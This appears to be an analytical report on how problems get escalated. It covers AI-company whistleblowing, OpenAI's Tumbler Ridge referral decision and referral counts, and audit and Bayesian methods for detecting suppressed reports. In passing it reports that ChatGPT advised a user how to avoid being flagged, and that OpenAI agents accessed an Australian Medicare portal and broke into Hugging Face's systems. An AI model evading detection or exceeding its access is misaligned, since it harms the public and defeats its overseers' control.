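Employees of AI developers can see dangerous faults long before customers or regulators do. Several developers have policies meant to protect employees who report problems, and SB 53 also requires some to offer an anonymous reporting channel. The AI companies that answered questions for Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025) said their policies protect people who report in good faith or with reasonable cause, even if they are not certain that anyone has broken a rule.

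*Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies*, a campaign post based on interviews with current and former staff, reports that many did not know, understand or trust their company's internal whistleblowing system. One person said it felt "uncomfortable to inquire about them directly". Another expected "subtle, indirect consequences" from using the official channels, not dismissal. A written ban on retaliation offers limited protection against such consequences, because an employee who loses interesting work can rarely prove why. The interviews show that the distrust exists but not how common it is, and the campaigners had a reason to emphasize it because they wanted companies to publish their policies.

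*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) describes a survey by Movchan Agency. Its much-quoted finding is that 82% of AI workers had stayed quiet about a safety, capability or accuracy concern in an internal meeting because speaking felt professionally risky, and 54% had done so more than once. When asked why, 42% cited fear of being blacklisted in the industry and 40% cited fear of losing shares in the company.

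The 82% does not measure the share of workers who have withheld a report. Someone who stays quiet in a meeting may write to a manager afterwards, and a doubt about accuracy may be far less serious than a reportable problem. People with a grievance are also more likely to answer a survey about silence, so the figure depends heavily on how Movchan recruited respondents.

Interviews suggest that acting on problems is harder than noticing them. University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* (2026) describes a study in which engineers readily identified problems such as inaccurate outputs and unfair automated decisions, but many lacked the authority, incentives or support to act on them. The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026) reports that when the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and publicly criticised the industry, a colleague wrote in a staff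 group chat: "It’s what we’ve all been saying." Concerns shared only in a group chat have not been escalated. Some AI workers have since urged top executives to pause development, according to the same report.

Disputed dismissals may also discourage employees from reporting. In the commentary *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch and two co-authors (2026) describe how OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers around the start of October 2026. The company said they had mishandled sensitive information outside its procedures. The researchers deny this, and one says he was told that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. Koch helps AI whistleblowers and is not a neutral observer, but colleagues who cannot tell which account is true may still decide that raising a concern is too risky.

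A better survey is under way for staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. AIWI, a non-profit that works to protect AI employees, developed it with Coventry University. The questions cover what concerns people could raise, what stops them, how their company evaluates concerns and which channels they can use. Every question is optional, including the one about who their employer is, and AIWI advises people not to answer on a work device.

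Anonymity makes it hard to confirm that respondents really work at these companies. AIWI plans to include questions that only insiders could easily answer and to look for inconsistent responses. It promises to collect no metadata but also says it will monitor metadata on how people complete the survey, and a nervous employee might notice the contradiction. AIWI intends to publish a report without comparing companies, but it does not appear to have released any results yet.

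No AI developer appears to publish how many safety concerns its employees raise internally or what happens to those concerns. No published survey of a representative sample of these employees seems to measure how many have withheld a concern either, so their reporting rate is unknown.

Each year, a company could publish the number of concerns raised by subject and channel, the share it confirmed, how long it took to respond, what it changed and how many people complained of retaliation. It could do this without naming anyone, although a small company might have to combine several years of figures. Outsiders would still need an independent survey of staff to interpret the figures.

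## Following reports from the first reader to the oversight body

Even when operators report problems, their reports may not reach the board. In the troubled claims office, operators report 12 problems a year and managers forward 6 of them. The board cannot know about the other 6 unless someone records every report as soon as the operator sends it.

### Recording each decision

A stage log has one line for each person who handles a report. Each line gives the date the report arrived, the decision, the date of the decision, who made it and why. The log below follows one invented report about a payment that an operator corrected. The office's rule requires team leaders to send reports straight to the board, but team leaders in the troubled office send them through a claims manager.

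| Stage | Received | Decided | Decision | Reason | Decided by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team leader | 3 March | 5 March | Forward | Recommended payment was €1,400 too low | Motor team leader |
| Claims manager | 5 March | 26 March | Close | Operator had already corrected it | Claims manager |
| Oversight board | Never | | | | |

The reason for closing the report was invalid, because the rule requires operators to report errors they have already corrected. If the log entry had been only "closed", nobody could have seen this. The claims manager also kept the report for three weeks, although the rule gives the team leader five working days to get it to the board.

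The software should create the log entry when the operator presses the report button, and notify the board's staff at the same time. If team leaders create the entries themselves, they can stop a report by never entering it. If operators made 3 of the 12 reports in conversation and nobody wrote them down, the log would show 6 of 9 reports forwarded, or 67%, when the real figure was 6 of 12, or 50%.

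If several people read a report, the log should record what each of them recommended. Otherwise a decision a manager made against the advice of three reviewers will look the same as a unanimous one.

The log must also link reports about the same fault. The public inquiry into the 2024 murder of three girls in Southport, England, found that the authorities had not connected reports about the killer. He had been referred three times to Prevent, the UK's counter-extremism programme. According to the Home Office's *The Southport Inquiry* (2026), a statement to Parliament, officials considered each referral individually when they should have seen a cumulative risk. In the claims office, a team leader who is about to close a minor report should be able to see that two other teams have reported the same fault.

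Linking also prevents double counting. OpenAI says in its child-safety figures for early 2025 that it may submit several reports about one user or one piece of content. An office that may also send several reports about one problem should give each problem a case number and count cases separately from reports.

### Calculating the forwarding rate

The troubled office's log for the whole year might look like this.

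| Stage | Received | Passed on | Closed | Still open | Median time to decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team leaders | 12 | 9 | 3 | 0 | 2 working days |
| Claims manager | 9 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 14 working days |

Team leaders pass on 75% of the reports they receive and the claims manager passes on 67%. Multiplying the two gives the forwarding rate, 50%. The claims manager takes seven times as long to decide, so that stage is the better place to start looking for delays.

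The open report has been waiting for seven months. If the office left it out, the forwarding rate would rise to 6 of 11 (55%), and managers could improve their figures by never deciding whether to forward a report. The office should count a report as not forwarded once its deadline has passed, and revise the figure if the report is forwarded later.

The median has a similar weakness because it covers only reports on which someone made a decision. The office should also calculate the share of all reports that reached the board on time. If 2 of the 12 did, the on-time forwarding rate is 17%.

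Managers are right to stop some reports. Suppose operators had also sent 8 reports that did not meet the criteria, and managers had closed all 8. The forwarding rate would be 30% (6 of 20), even though managers had forwarded half of the reports that met the criteria (6 of 12). An independent reviewer must therefore read the closed reports before the board draws conclusions from the forwarding rate.

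With 12 reports, the 95% interval for the forwarding rate runs from about 25% to 75%. Managers forwarded 5 of the 10 reports in the planted-error test, and adding those 10 narrows the interval only to between 31% and 69%. That is far too wide to compare one team leader with another, but an afternoon is enough for the board's staff to read all six reports that never reached them.

OpenAI publishes a two-stage count of this kind for governments' requests for user data. In the second half of 2025, it received 224 requests for data other than the content of conversations and disclosed data in response to 146 of them, or 65%. It received 75 requests for content and disclosed data in response to 62, or 83%. It also received 10 emergency requests and disclosed data in response to 1. Without the reasons for the other nine emergency decisions, readers can't tell whether OpenAI was too cautious or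 the requests were poor.

### Finding reports that someone stopped

The board should first look for reasons for closing reports that contradict the rule, such as "no loss" or "cause unknown". It should also look for blank reasons, severity ratings lowered shortly before closure, missing report numbers, and closures that cluster just before managers publish their quarterly figures. None of these proves that anyone meant to hide a problem. A team leader who closes many reports may supervise new operators who report many trivial errors.

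An auditor should ask for records that come from different people, so that nobody can remove a report from all of them.

| Record | What an auditor can find in it |
|---|---|
| The software's full list of reports, including deleted and withdrawn ones | Reports missing from the managers' log |
| The edit history of each report | Lowered severity ratings and reasons added afterwards |
| The board's own list of reports received | Reports marked as forwarded that never arrived |
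| The criteria in force on the date of each decision | Decisions that broke the rule, and reports that an earlier rule excluded |
| Messages and minutes about disputed reports | Recommendations to escalate that someone overruled |
| Operators' own copies and the anonymous channel | Reports that nobody entered |

The auditor should get the software's records from the technicians who run it, because managers should not choose the evidence about their own decisions. An independent reader should then review a mixture of closed and forwarded reports, without knowing which are which, and decide which ones to forward. If the reader would have forwarded most of the closed ones, managers are stopping reports that the board should see.

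When the record names who made each decision, managers who expect blame for every report they stop may forward everything, as the banks do in Takáts's model. The board should therefore not punish them for honest mistakes.

### OpenAI and the Tumbler Ridge killings

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT account for violent content. Staff reviewed the account, and OpenAI banned it but did not tell the police. On 10 February 2026, the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at a secondary school.

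The police would have investigated the user, not ChatGPT, so a referral to them differs from an escalation about a faulty AI system. But as in the claims office, staff noticed a possible danger, and somebody decided whether to report it to an outside authority.

The three accounts of that decision do not have equal standing. OpenAI has described its reasons, The Wall Street Journal has reported what people familiar with the matter said, and the lawsuits contain allegations that no court has tested.

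| | OpenAI's statements | The Journal's reporting | The lawsuits' allegations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers' view | The company identified no credible and imminent planning | About a dozen staff reviewed the account, and some wanted to tell the police | Investigators found a credible threat and recommended telling the police |
| Who decided | Not Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer | Company leaders | The global affairs team, which Lehane leads |
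| Why | The case did not meet the threshold for a referral | Leaders chose a ban instead; in wider debates, the legal team stressed privacy | Executives put the company's image ahead of safety |

Within days of the first press reports, OpenAI said it had considered a referral, but that the activity did not appear to show "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others" (CityNews, *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence*, 2026). O’Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, repeated this in a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February. She added that the company had since made its criteria more flexible and would refer the same account if it found it today. She did not mention any disagreement among staff in the letter. In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town in a public letter (Quiroz-Gutierrez,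 *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town where OpenAI failed to alert police*, 2026).

The figure of roughly a dozen reviewers comes from the Journal, as cited in *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* (2026) by Edelson, the law firm that represents the victims' families. Harrison Dupré's *OpenAI Just Published an Absolutely Bizarre Blog Post* also cites the Journal's report that several reviewers urged leaders to alert local officials.

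Seven families sued in April, and thirty more people who had been at the school sued on 2 September. The later complaints allege that Lehane's team overruled the investigators, and that he and Altman approve decisions about police referrals. In NPR's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026), OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said it was "absolutely false" that Lehane had been involved in the original decision or that investigators reported to him. Kwon also denied that political or public-relations factors played a part. In the quoted remarks, he did not say who had made the decision.

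British Columbia filed its own suit on 21 September. *B.C. sues OpenAI* (Sharma, 2026) counts it as the 38th in the same US court. The number of lawsuits is a poor measure of how strong the evidence is. The province's eight legal claims have the same headings as the first eight in a family's complaint from April. The central claim, that an AI company has a duty to warn the police, relies on a 1976 California case about a psychotherapist, and no court has applied that duty to an AI company. At the time, OpenAI had not answered the substance of any of the suits, but it had asked the court to dismiss the first seven, arguing that British Columbia was a better place to hear them.

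The three accounts disagree about what the reviewers recommended, who decided and why. A stage log should record all of these. If OpenAI kept such a log in June 2025, it could resolve much of the dispute.

The log would also help distinguish two failures. If the account did not meet the threshold in force in 2025, OpenAI's leaders applied the criteria correctly, but the criteria were too narrow. If it did meet the threshold, they stopped a report that should have gone to the police. OpenAI's statement that it would refer the account today is consistent with either explanation.

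The chatbot's own behavior may also have needed a separate report. The magazine Mother Jones reported that ChatGPT had advised the user on how to avoid being flagged, according to CityNews' *New report on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats ‘deeply disturbing’* (2026). If so, the chatbot was at fault, and someone should have told the people at OpenAI who could change it. A log that covered only whether to call the police would not have recorded this fault.

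### The case against more referrals

OpenAI argues that too many referrals would also do harm, because an unannounced police visit can distress the account holder and referrals raise privacy concerns. According to Mint, the Journal reported that staff debated this at a meeting in the summer of 2025, where they used about ten cases to work out criteria for referrals. Investigators wanted to refer far more cases than the company did. The legal team, reportedly echoing Altman's views, wanted more privacy for users.

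One case they reviewed involved a student in Tennessee who seemed to be planning a school shooting and had been reported by OpenAI. Staff also debated a teenager in Texas who role-played a shooting at his school with ChatGPT for hours and uploaded a map of the building and photos of himself with a gun. Leaders decided not to refer him. As far as employees knew, he had committed no violence, but the decision could still have been wrong, because he could have been dangerous without ever acting. Likewise, the Tumbler Ridge killings don't show that OpenAI should have referred every similar user.

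Other companies worry about the volume of reports. YouTube's head of UK public policy told the Southport Inquiry that the authorities would be "inundated" if the company referred all the hate speech it removed, according to LBC's *Police would be ‘inundated’ if YouTube reported all hate speech, inquiry hears*. One way to handle large numbers is to send reports through a clearing house. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports of suspected child exploitation in the first half of 2026. Such reports go first to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a US clearing house that reviews them and sends them on to the police. Threats of violence may be harder to sort, because a violent conversation may be fiction, whereas an image can be illegal in itself.

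The privacy argument is reasonable, and OpenAI could support it by counting how many referrals led the police to someone who posed no threat, and how many of those people or their families said the visit had harmed them. Critics who want more referrals also need these figures.

### From 30 referrals a year to 200 a quarter

The Journal put OpenAI's usual number of police referrals at about 15 to 30 a year. On 30 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had made "over 200" between July and September, according to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*. If that quarter was typical, the annual figure would be at least 800:

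**200 × 4 ÷ 30 ≈ 27**

**200 × 4 ÷ 15 ≈ 53**

Referrals therefore rose to at least 27 to 53 times their earlier level. This comparison is rough because the old figure comes from unnamed sources and the new one from the company, a single quarter may not be typical, and the Journal's "cases" may not be the same unit as OpenAI's "referrals".

User growth cannot explain an increase this large. Even if the number of ChatGPT users had tripled, referrals per user would still have risen at least 9 to 18 times. For a service with 300 million users, 27-fold growth would mean about 8 billion users, close to the world's population.

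OpenAI must therefore have found more cases per user, referred a larger share of them, or both. The change in its criteria probably explains some of the increase, but its figures do not show how much. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (28 April 2026) describes the stages. Automated systems flag an account or conversation, and a trained reviewer assesses it in context. The most serious cases go to a deeper investigation with structured criteria, and OpenAI notifies the police if it finds an imminent and credible risk. OpenAI has published a figure for only the last stage. The table uses invented numbers to show why the earlier stages matter.

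| | Flagged cases a year | Referrals a year | Share referred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 10,000 | 25 | 0.25% |
| Now, if OpenAI flags more cases | 320,000 | 800 | 0.25% |
| Now, if OpenAI refers more readily | 10,000 | 800 | 8% |

The published figures are consistent with OpenAI's staff being as reluctant to call the police as before, if the company only flagged more cases, or 32 times as likely to call, if it only referred cases more readily. Even a full count of flagged cases could not give the capture rate, because it would leave out dangerous conversations that the automated system missed.

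The total also needs a breakdown. Rijo points out that OpenAI did not say which countries or agencies received the referrals, how many concerned threats to specific people, or how many led to arrests or charges. A rise mostly in vague threats would mean something different from a rise in threats to specific people.

OpenAI says the referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots, and its post links to news reports of two cases. In one, the FBI passed OpenAI's information to Brazil, where police arrested a farmer accused of planning to kill his son. He spent 54 days in custody before he was released with an electronic tag. His lawyer says he is innocent and argues that OpenAI handed over his messages without ChatGPT's replies. Two examples out of more than 200 cannot show how often referrals prevent violence, and an arrest does not prove there was a plot.

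No newer count seems to exist. HeadTopics' *Southport Inquiry*, a news aggregator's summary of OpenAI's evidence to the inquiry, gives the same figure of more than 200. OpenAI's transparency page gives totals for government requests and child-safety reports but not for referrals over violence. The company plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027 and update it every six months, according to Engadget's *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms* (2026). The first report will cover July to December 2026, Rijo reports, but OpenAI has not committed to publishing any particular figures.

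That report will start after the criteria changed, so it will need earlier figures to show the effect of the change. New safeguards may also cause another break in the series. CNA's *OpenAI to limit weapons information for teens on ChatGPT in violence-prevention push* says ChatGPT will be able to end conversations with users who fixate on violence. If those conversations end sooner, reviewers may have less evidence, and referrals could fall even if the number of dangerous users stays the same.

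### Separating slow noticing from slow reporting

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and reported it to the government on 10 September, 84 days after the event.

Without the exact day in August when OpenAI learned of the access, we can say only that it took between 44 and 74 days to notice and then between 10 and 40 days to report. Noticing took longer than reporting in either case, so better monitoring would probably have saved more time than faster reporting. But the range for reporting is too wide to judge whether the company acted promptly. The EU's usual limit is 15 days from awareness. That limit did not govern this report to Australia, but OpenAI would have met it only if it had learned of the access on or after 26 August.

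The stage log should therefore include the day anyone in the organisation first recognised the problem. Otherwise a company can measure its reporting time from the day a lawyer or senior manager confirmed what an engineer already knew, which would make a delay in reporting look like a delay in detection.

It should also say how the problem was discovered. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that campaigns for stricter oversight of OpenAI, the company took a week to realise that its models were responsible, and did so only after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack and reported it to law enforcement. That delay is much shorter than the one in the Medicare case, but it might have been longer if Hugging Face had not disclosed the attack.

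The Tumbler Ridge case had both kinds of delay. OpenAI flagged the first account about eight months before the killings but did not report it until afterwards. The user had also opened a second account, which OpenAI's system for catching banned users missed. The company found it only after the user's name became public, and then gave it to the police. Faster referrals would have helped only with the first account, because the second needed to be detected sooner.

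## Judging whether a low rate means few problems or suppressed reports

Studies conflict on whether a large number of reports is a good sign, and they measure several different things. A common view in safety management is that it is a good sign, because it means that staff speak up and managers can fix the problems they hear about. Welch (2021), in *Value of Compliance Data*, applies this view to company hotlines and calls the number of reports, adjusted for company size, a good starting point for judging a firm's compliance. If that is right, the claims board has reason to worry about receiving only 6 escalations a year.

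### Do safer organisations report more?

In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, Edmondson (1996) found that hospital units that rated their nurse manager's coaching more highly had more detected drug errors. She had expected well-led units to have fewer errors. Over six months, trained investigators looked for errors in eight units at two urban teaching hospitals by reading charts, visiting the units and collecting confidential reports. They found between 2.3 and 23.7 errors per 1,000 patient days, depending on the unit. The correlation between coaching ratings and detected errors was 0.74, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the two rankings match exactly.

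Her explanation is that staff in open units report errors that staff elsewhere keep to themselves. Errors that investigators knew about only from voluntary reports correlated at 0.79 with the manager's coaching. For errors that chart review also found, the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant. In the most authoritarian unit, a nurse who had hurt a patient said the manager made her feel "on trial".

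With only eight units, the 95% interval for the correlation of 0.74 runs from just above 0 to about 0.95. Edmondson also acknowledges that she could not separate the errors staff made from the errors that were detected. Her study is good evidence that openness can raise the error count, but it doesn't show that patients were safer in the open units.

Two larger studies looked for such a benefit in England. *Trends in healthcare incident reporting and relationship to safety and quality data* (Hutchinson, Young and colleagues, 2009) analysed 18 months of reports from all English acute hospitals. Hospitals with higher reporting rates scored better on safety culture in a staff survey and had better official ratings for risk management. A smaller share of their reports were about slips, trips and falls, which suggests that their staff reported more incidents of other kinds. But reporting rates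 had no apparent relationship with death rates.

Howell and colleagues compared hospitals again using figures for 2011, when staff were reporting far more incidents. The correlation between a hospital's reporting rate and its death rate, adjusted for how ill its patients were, was −0.01. The correlation between reporting rate and patient satisfaction was 0.09. Reporting rates were higher where staff said that their employer encouraged reporting (0.26) and lower where they said it punished people involved in incidents (−0.18). The share of staff who had seen an incident in the past month had no significant relationship with the reporting rate. Reporting rates therefore seem to depend more on how hospitals treat reports than on how often things go wrong, although all of these correlations are weak.

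The abstract of the same study also links more reports to fewer legal claims, but the study's tables do not support this. The correlation between all reports and claims was −0.15, which could easily be due to chance, and hospitals with more claims had more reports of actual harm. Howell and colleagues suggest that staff may report harm when they expect a patient to sue.

Death rates are a crude measure of safety, because most people who die in hospital do not die of a mistake. More reporting could therefore prevent some harm without visibly affecting mortality. *Exploring the impact of safety culture on incident reporting* (Kaya, Ustebay and Nixon, 2023) used machine learning to predict reporting at English hospitals from the staff survey. Compassionate culture, violence and harassment, and work pressure were among the important predictors. Like the earlier correlations with the staff survey,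 these results help explain why people report but do not show whether patients benefit.

In *Passenger-mortality Risk Estimates Provide Perspectives About Airline Safety* (Flight Safety Foundation, 2000), Arnold Barnett and Alexander Wang estimated, for each large US airline, the chance that a passenger on a randomly chosen flight would die. They compared this with the airline's rate of nonfatal incidents and accidents between January 1990 and March 1996. Airlines with higher rates of nonfatal events had a slightly lower risk of death, with correlations of −0.10 for incidents and −0.34 for serious accidents.

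Chance is a more likely explanation for this result than an open reporting culture. If reporting culture were the cause, the relationship should be strongest for minor incidents, which are the easiest to leave unreported, but it was weakest for them. A single crash with no survivors can triple an airline's measured risk, and USAir's risk went from about a fifth of its competitors' in one decade to five times theirs in the next. The study does show that an airline's nonfatal events were a poor guide to its risk of a fatal one.

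The most favourable evidence comes from Welch's own research with Stephen Stubben. Their *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020) analysed nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 US public companies. Companies with more reports later had fewer and smaller government fines and major lawsuits. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Internal Whistleblowing’s Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018) gives figures from an earlier version of the study. A company whose use of its reporting system was one standard deviation higher had 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits over the next three years and paid 20.4% less in settlements.

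Good management could explain both parts of this result. In the earlier version, companies with weaker governance used their reporting systems less, and they may also break the law more often. The data came from NAVEX Global, which sells reporting systems. About 55% of the reports concerned matters such as harassment and discrimination, where an employee who gets a fair hearing may decide not to sue. This reason not to sue would not apply to faults in a claims system, because the people who lose money are customers.

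An alert to a hospital emergency team is more closely linked to its effect, because the team treats the patient at once. *Long term effect of a medical emergency team on cardiac arrests* (Jones, Bellomo and colleagues, 2005) followed a Melbourne hospital for four years after it introduced such a team. Cardiac arrests fell from 4.06 to 1.90 per 1,000 admissions. Years with more calls to the team had fewer arrests, with one fewer for every 17 extra calls. But calls rose and arrests fell over the same years, so any other gradual improvement in care would have produced the same pattern. Arrests had already fallen to 2.45 per 1,000 while the hospital was educating its staff, before the team started work.

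*Does implementing a rapid response system decrease the number of in-hospital cardiac arrests* (Te Velde and colleagues, 2011) compared two sites of one Dutch hospital. At the site where staff made about 11 calls to the rapid response team per 1,000 patients, arrests fell from 2.6 to 0.6 per 1,000 between 2007 and 2010. At the other site, where staff made about 3 calls per 1,000, arrests stayed at 1.4. But the first site started with nearly twice the arrest rate, so some of its improvement may have been a return to normal after a bad year. *Effect of introduction of a rapid response system*, which covers 20 years at a children's hospital, also found lower mortality when staff called the team more often.

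In *The critical role of timely medical emergency team activation*, Bachmann, Michimura and colleagues (2025) studied individual patients rather than comparing whole hospitals or years. Each hour between a patient's first abnormal vital signs and the call to the emergency team was associated with 3% higher odds of death within 30 days. This is more persuasive evidence that delay matters, although patients whose condition is hard to recognise may differ from the rest in ways the adjustment missed.

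The randomised trial MERIT found no such benefit. Jones and colleagues report that 12 Australian hospitals in the trial introduced a team and 11 did not, and that the rate of cardiac arrests did not differ significantly between the two groups. They object that the trial lasted only six months and that its hospitals had about a fifth as many calls as theirs. The objection is reasonable, but the evidence for a benefit still comes mainly from weaker designs. An escalation to a board is less direct than a call to an emergency team, because it prevents harm only if the board acts on it.

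These studies may conflict partly because the organisations in each study differ in different ways. If ten claims offices each had 240 problems a year but capture rates ranging from 0.025 to 0.25, their boards would receive between 6 and 60 escalations, and the board with 60 could fix the most faults. If the ten offices instead had the same capture rate of 0.5 but between 10 and 200 problems, the office with the most escalations would be the most dangerous. Real organisations differ in both capture rate and number of problems, so the correlation between reports and safety could be positive, negative or close to zero.

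### From a group of hospitals to a single office

Even a real correlation across many organisations says little about any one of them. Suppose the board of a hospital with a below-average reporting rate wants to know whether the hospital also discourages reporting more than most. If both measures follow a bell curve, so that half of all hospitals are below average on each, the chance is:

**½ + arcsin(correlation) ÷ π**

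With the arcsine in radians, the correlation of 0.26 between reporting and encouragement gives the board about a 58% chance of drawing the right conclusion, compared with 50% for a coin toss. A correlation as strong as Edmondson's 0.74 would raise that chance to about 77%, so the board would still be wrong nearly one time in four.

Howell and colleagues recommend against using reporting rates to assess a hospital's safety, although England's hospital regulator was doing so at the time. In its annual comparison of companies' reporting figures, NAVEX (2024) similarly describes a rate above or below the normal range as a reason to look more closely.

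### Signs that distinguish the three explanations

The claims board therefore needs evidence from its own office. The table lists the signs the board could look for and what it would expect to see under each explanation of a low count.

| Sign | Few problems | Unnoticed problems | Suppressed reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit of closed files | Reviewers find almost nothing | Problems that nobody corrected or questioned | Problems that operators corrected or questioned but the board never heard about |
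| Planted errors | Most reach the board | Operators approve most of them | Operators notice many, but few reports reach the board |
| Severe reports without minor ones | Too few reports to show a pattern | Obvious errors arrive and subtle ones do not, whatever their severity | Only errors too serious to hide arrive |
| Harms first learned of from outsiders | Rare | Common, and they surprise the operators | Common, and some operators already knew |
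| Silence concentrated in some teams | Those teams handle simpler claims | Those teams are busier or less experienced | Those teams share a manager or a bonus scheme |
| A fall after a change of manager or bonus | Corrections fall too, and audits stay clean | Corrections fall too, but audits find more problems | Corrections continue at the same rate |
| Named and anonymous reports | Few of either | Few of either | Anonymous reports describe faults that nobody reports by name |

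Audits and planted errors deserve the most weight because they do not depend on what operators or managers choose to tell the board. A small audit is much better at showing that problems exist than at showing why the board never heard of them. In the troubled office, 234 problems a year fail to reach the board, and operators noticed 54 of those. If reviewers found 3 of the 234, there would be a 45% chance that operators had noticed none of the three. The board might then blame automation bias alone and miss that operators were also withholding reports.

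Minor problems can be underreported because of who files the reports, even when no one is suppressing them. In the English data, the odds that a report concerned a death were three times as high when a doctor filed it as when another member of staff did. Likewise, if senior operators file most of the reports in a claims office, those reports could be mainly about severe errors.

When a customer, a journalist or another company is the first to report a harm, the board should find out who in the office, if anyone, already knew. Otherwise it cannot tell whether the problem went unnoticed or was suppressed. The answers are more reliable if the board checks the file's history before interviewing anyone.

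Comparing teams is worthwhile because staff can hold back reports in some teams and not in others. Edmondson told Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* that the differences she found were characteristic of small work groups, typically of four to 20 people, and not of whole organisations. But with 30 teams and 6 escalations, at least 24 teams in the claims office will have sent none, so having no escalations doesn't show that a team is holding back reports. A better warning sign is a team that makes many large corrections and never reports one. It would also be suspicious if all 6 escalations came from the same team, since the chance of that is about 1 in 24 million if teams are the same size and do similar work.

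If escalations fall after a new manager arrives, the board should check whether they also fell in teams that kept their manager, since a software update or a change in the mix of claims may have caused the drop.

Anonymous reports need a similar comparison. In one example from Welch's slides, the share of reports that were anonymous ranged from 33% in one business unit to 81% in another. The board would have to read the reports to know whether a high share reflects fear of a manager.

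### How far an audit should change the board's mind

Some of these signs can be turned into numbers with Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a belief in the light of evidence:

**odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio**

The likelihood ratio is the chance of seeing the evidence in the healthy office divided by the chance of seeing it in the troubled one. If the board initially considers the two kinds of office equally likely, the odds are 1 to 1. The healthy office would average 6.2 escalations a year and the troubled one 6.0. The chance of exactly 6 in a year is about 16% in both, so the likelihood ratio is about 1 and the odds barely change.

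If independent reviewers examined 1,500 decisions drawn at random from the year's 120,000, they would find an average of 0.1 problems in the healthy office (1,500 × 8 ÷ 120,000) and 3 in the troubled one. The Poisson formula gives the chance of finding any particular number of problems.

| Problems found | Chance in the healthy office | Chance in the troubled office | What the result favours |
|---|---|---|---|
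| 0 | 90% | 5% | Healthy office, by 18 to 1 |
| 1 | 9% | 15% | Troubled office, by 1.7 to 1 |
| 2 | 0.5% | 22% | Troubled office, by 50 to 1 |
| 3 | 0.015% | 22% | Troubled office, by about 1,500 to 1 |

A clean audit would raise the probability that the office is healthy from 50% to 95%. Finding one problem would leave the board almost as uncertain as before, so the board should have more files reviewed before it draws a conclusion. If reviewers left out the files that operators had already escalated, a clean audit would still favour the healthy office by 18 to 1, and finding 3 problems would be even stronger evidence against it, because a healthy office has only about 2 unescalated problems a year.

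The result also depends on what the board believed before the audit. If operators' complaints about a manager had already convinced it that the troubled office was three times as likely as the healthy one, a clean audit would bring the odds to 6 to 1 in favour of the healthy office, a probability of 86%.

These figures assume that reviewers make no mistakes. If reviewers detect only 75% of problems, a clean audit favours the healthy office by about 9 to 1 instead of 18 to 1. False alarms weaken the evidence more if nobody checks them. If reviewers also wrongly flag 1 in every 1,000 correct files, three flagged files favour the troubled office by only 1.2 to 1 instead of 1,500 to 1.

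### The answer depends on which offices the board considers

The 95% probability assumes the office is one of these two. An office with 60 problems and a capture rate of 0.1 would also send 6 escalations a year. The next table adds this intermediate office and gives all three the same starting probability.

| | Healthy office | Middling office | Troubled office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reportable problems a year | 8 | 60 | 240 |
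| Average number found in 1,500 files | 0.1 | 0.75 | 3 |
| Probability before the audit | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Probability after a clean audit | 63% | 33% | 3% |
| Probability after 3 problems | Under 0.1% | 13% | 87% |

With the middling office included as a possibility, the same clean audit puts the probability that the office is healthy at 63% instead of 95%. The audit nearly rules out the troubled office, but it favours the healthy office over the middling one by less than 2 to 1. Reviewers would need to find no problems in about 6,700 files to raise that ratio to 18 to 1. Including the middling office matters much less when the audit finds 3 problems, because the middling and troubled offices both miss at least nine in ten of their problems, and the board would have to act in either case.

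The board should therefore include at least one scenario that it would find uncomfortable and that is hard to tell from the healthy office. It should also distrust very large ratios, because odds of 1,500 to 1 mean that the healthy office fits the result very badly, but not that the troubled office matches the real one.

Other scenarios differ only in why problems go unreported. Suppose operators in an inattentive office notice 3% of problems and report 95% of those, while operators in a silent office notice 95% and report 3%. If each office has 240 problems and managers forward 90% of reports, each office's board will receive about 6 escalations. An audit of 1,500 files from either office will contain an average of 3 problems, so reviewers can't tell the two offices apart by the number of problems they find.

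A single planted error could nearly distinguish the silent office from the inattentive one. Noticing it would favour the silent office by about 32 to 1 (0.95 ÷ 0.03), and missing it would favour the inattentive office by about 19 to 1. In the invented test, operators noticed 50 of 200 planted errors, far more than expected from the inattentive office but far fewer than expected from the silent one. That result points to an office where operators both miss problems and fail to report those they notice.

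The board can multiply the likelihood ratios of several pieces of evidence only if each adds something new. Multiplying the ratios for two clean audits of 1,500 files gives about 330 to 1 in favour of the healthy office over the troubled one. That figure overstates the evidence if the same reviewers did both audits and wrongly believed that a policy excluded flood damage, because they would have missed the same errors twice and the second audit would add much less evidence than the first.

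No one has measured the probabilities that the formula needs for signs such as severe reports without minor ones. Board members can still estimate how much more often they would expect the sign under one explanation than another. If they estimate three times as often, the sign should count for much less than a clean audit, which has a ratio of 18 to 1. Writing the estimate down before looking at the data makes it harder to adjust later to fit a preferred conclusion.

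### What to check first when money is short

A full audit of 1,500 files takes 750 hours. The claims board can often get a useful answer in less time by starting with existing evidence.

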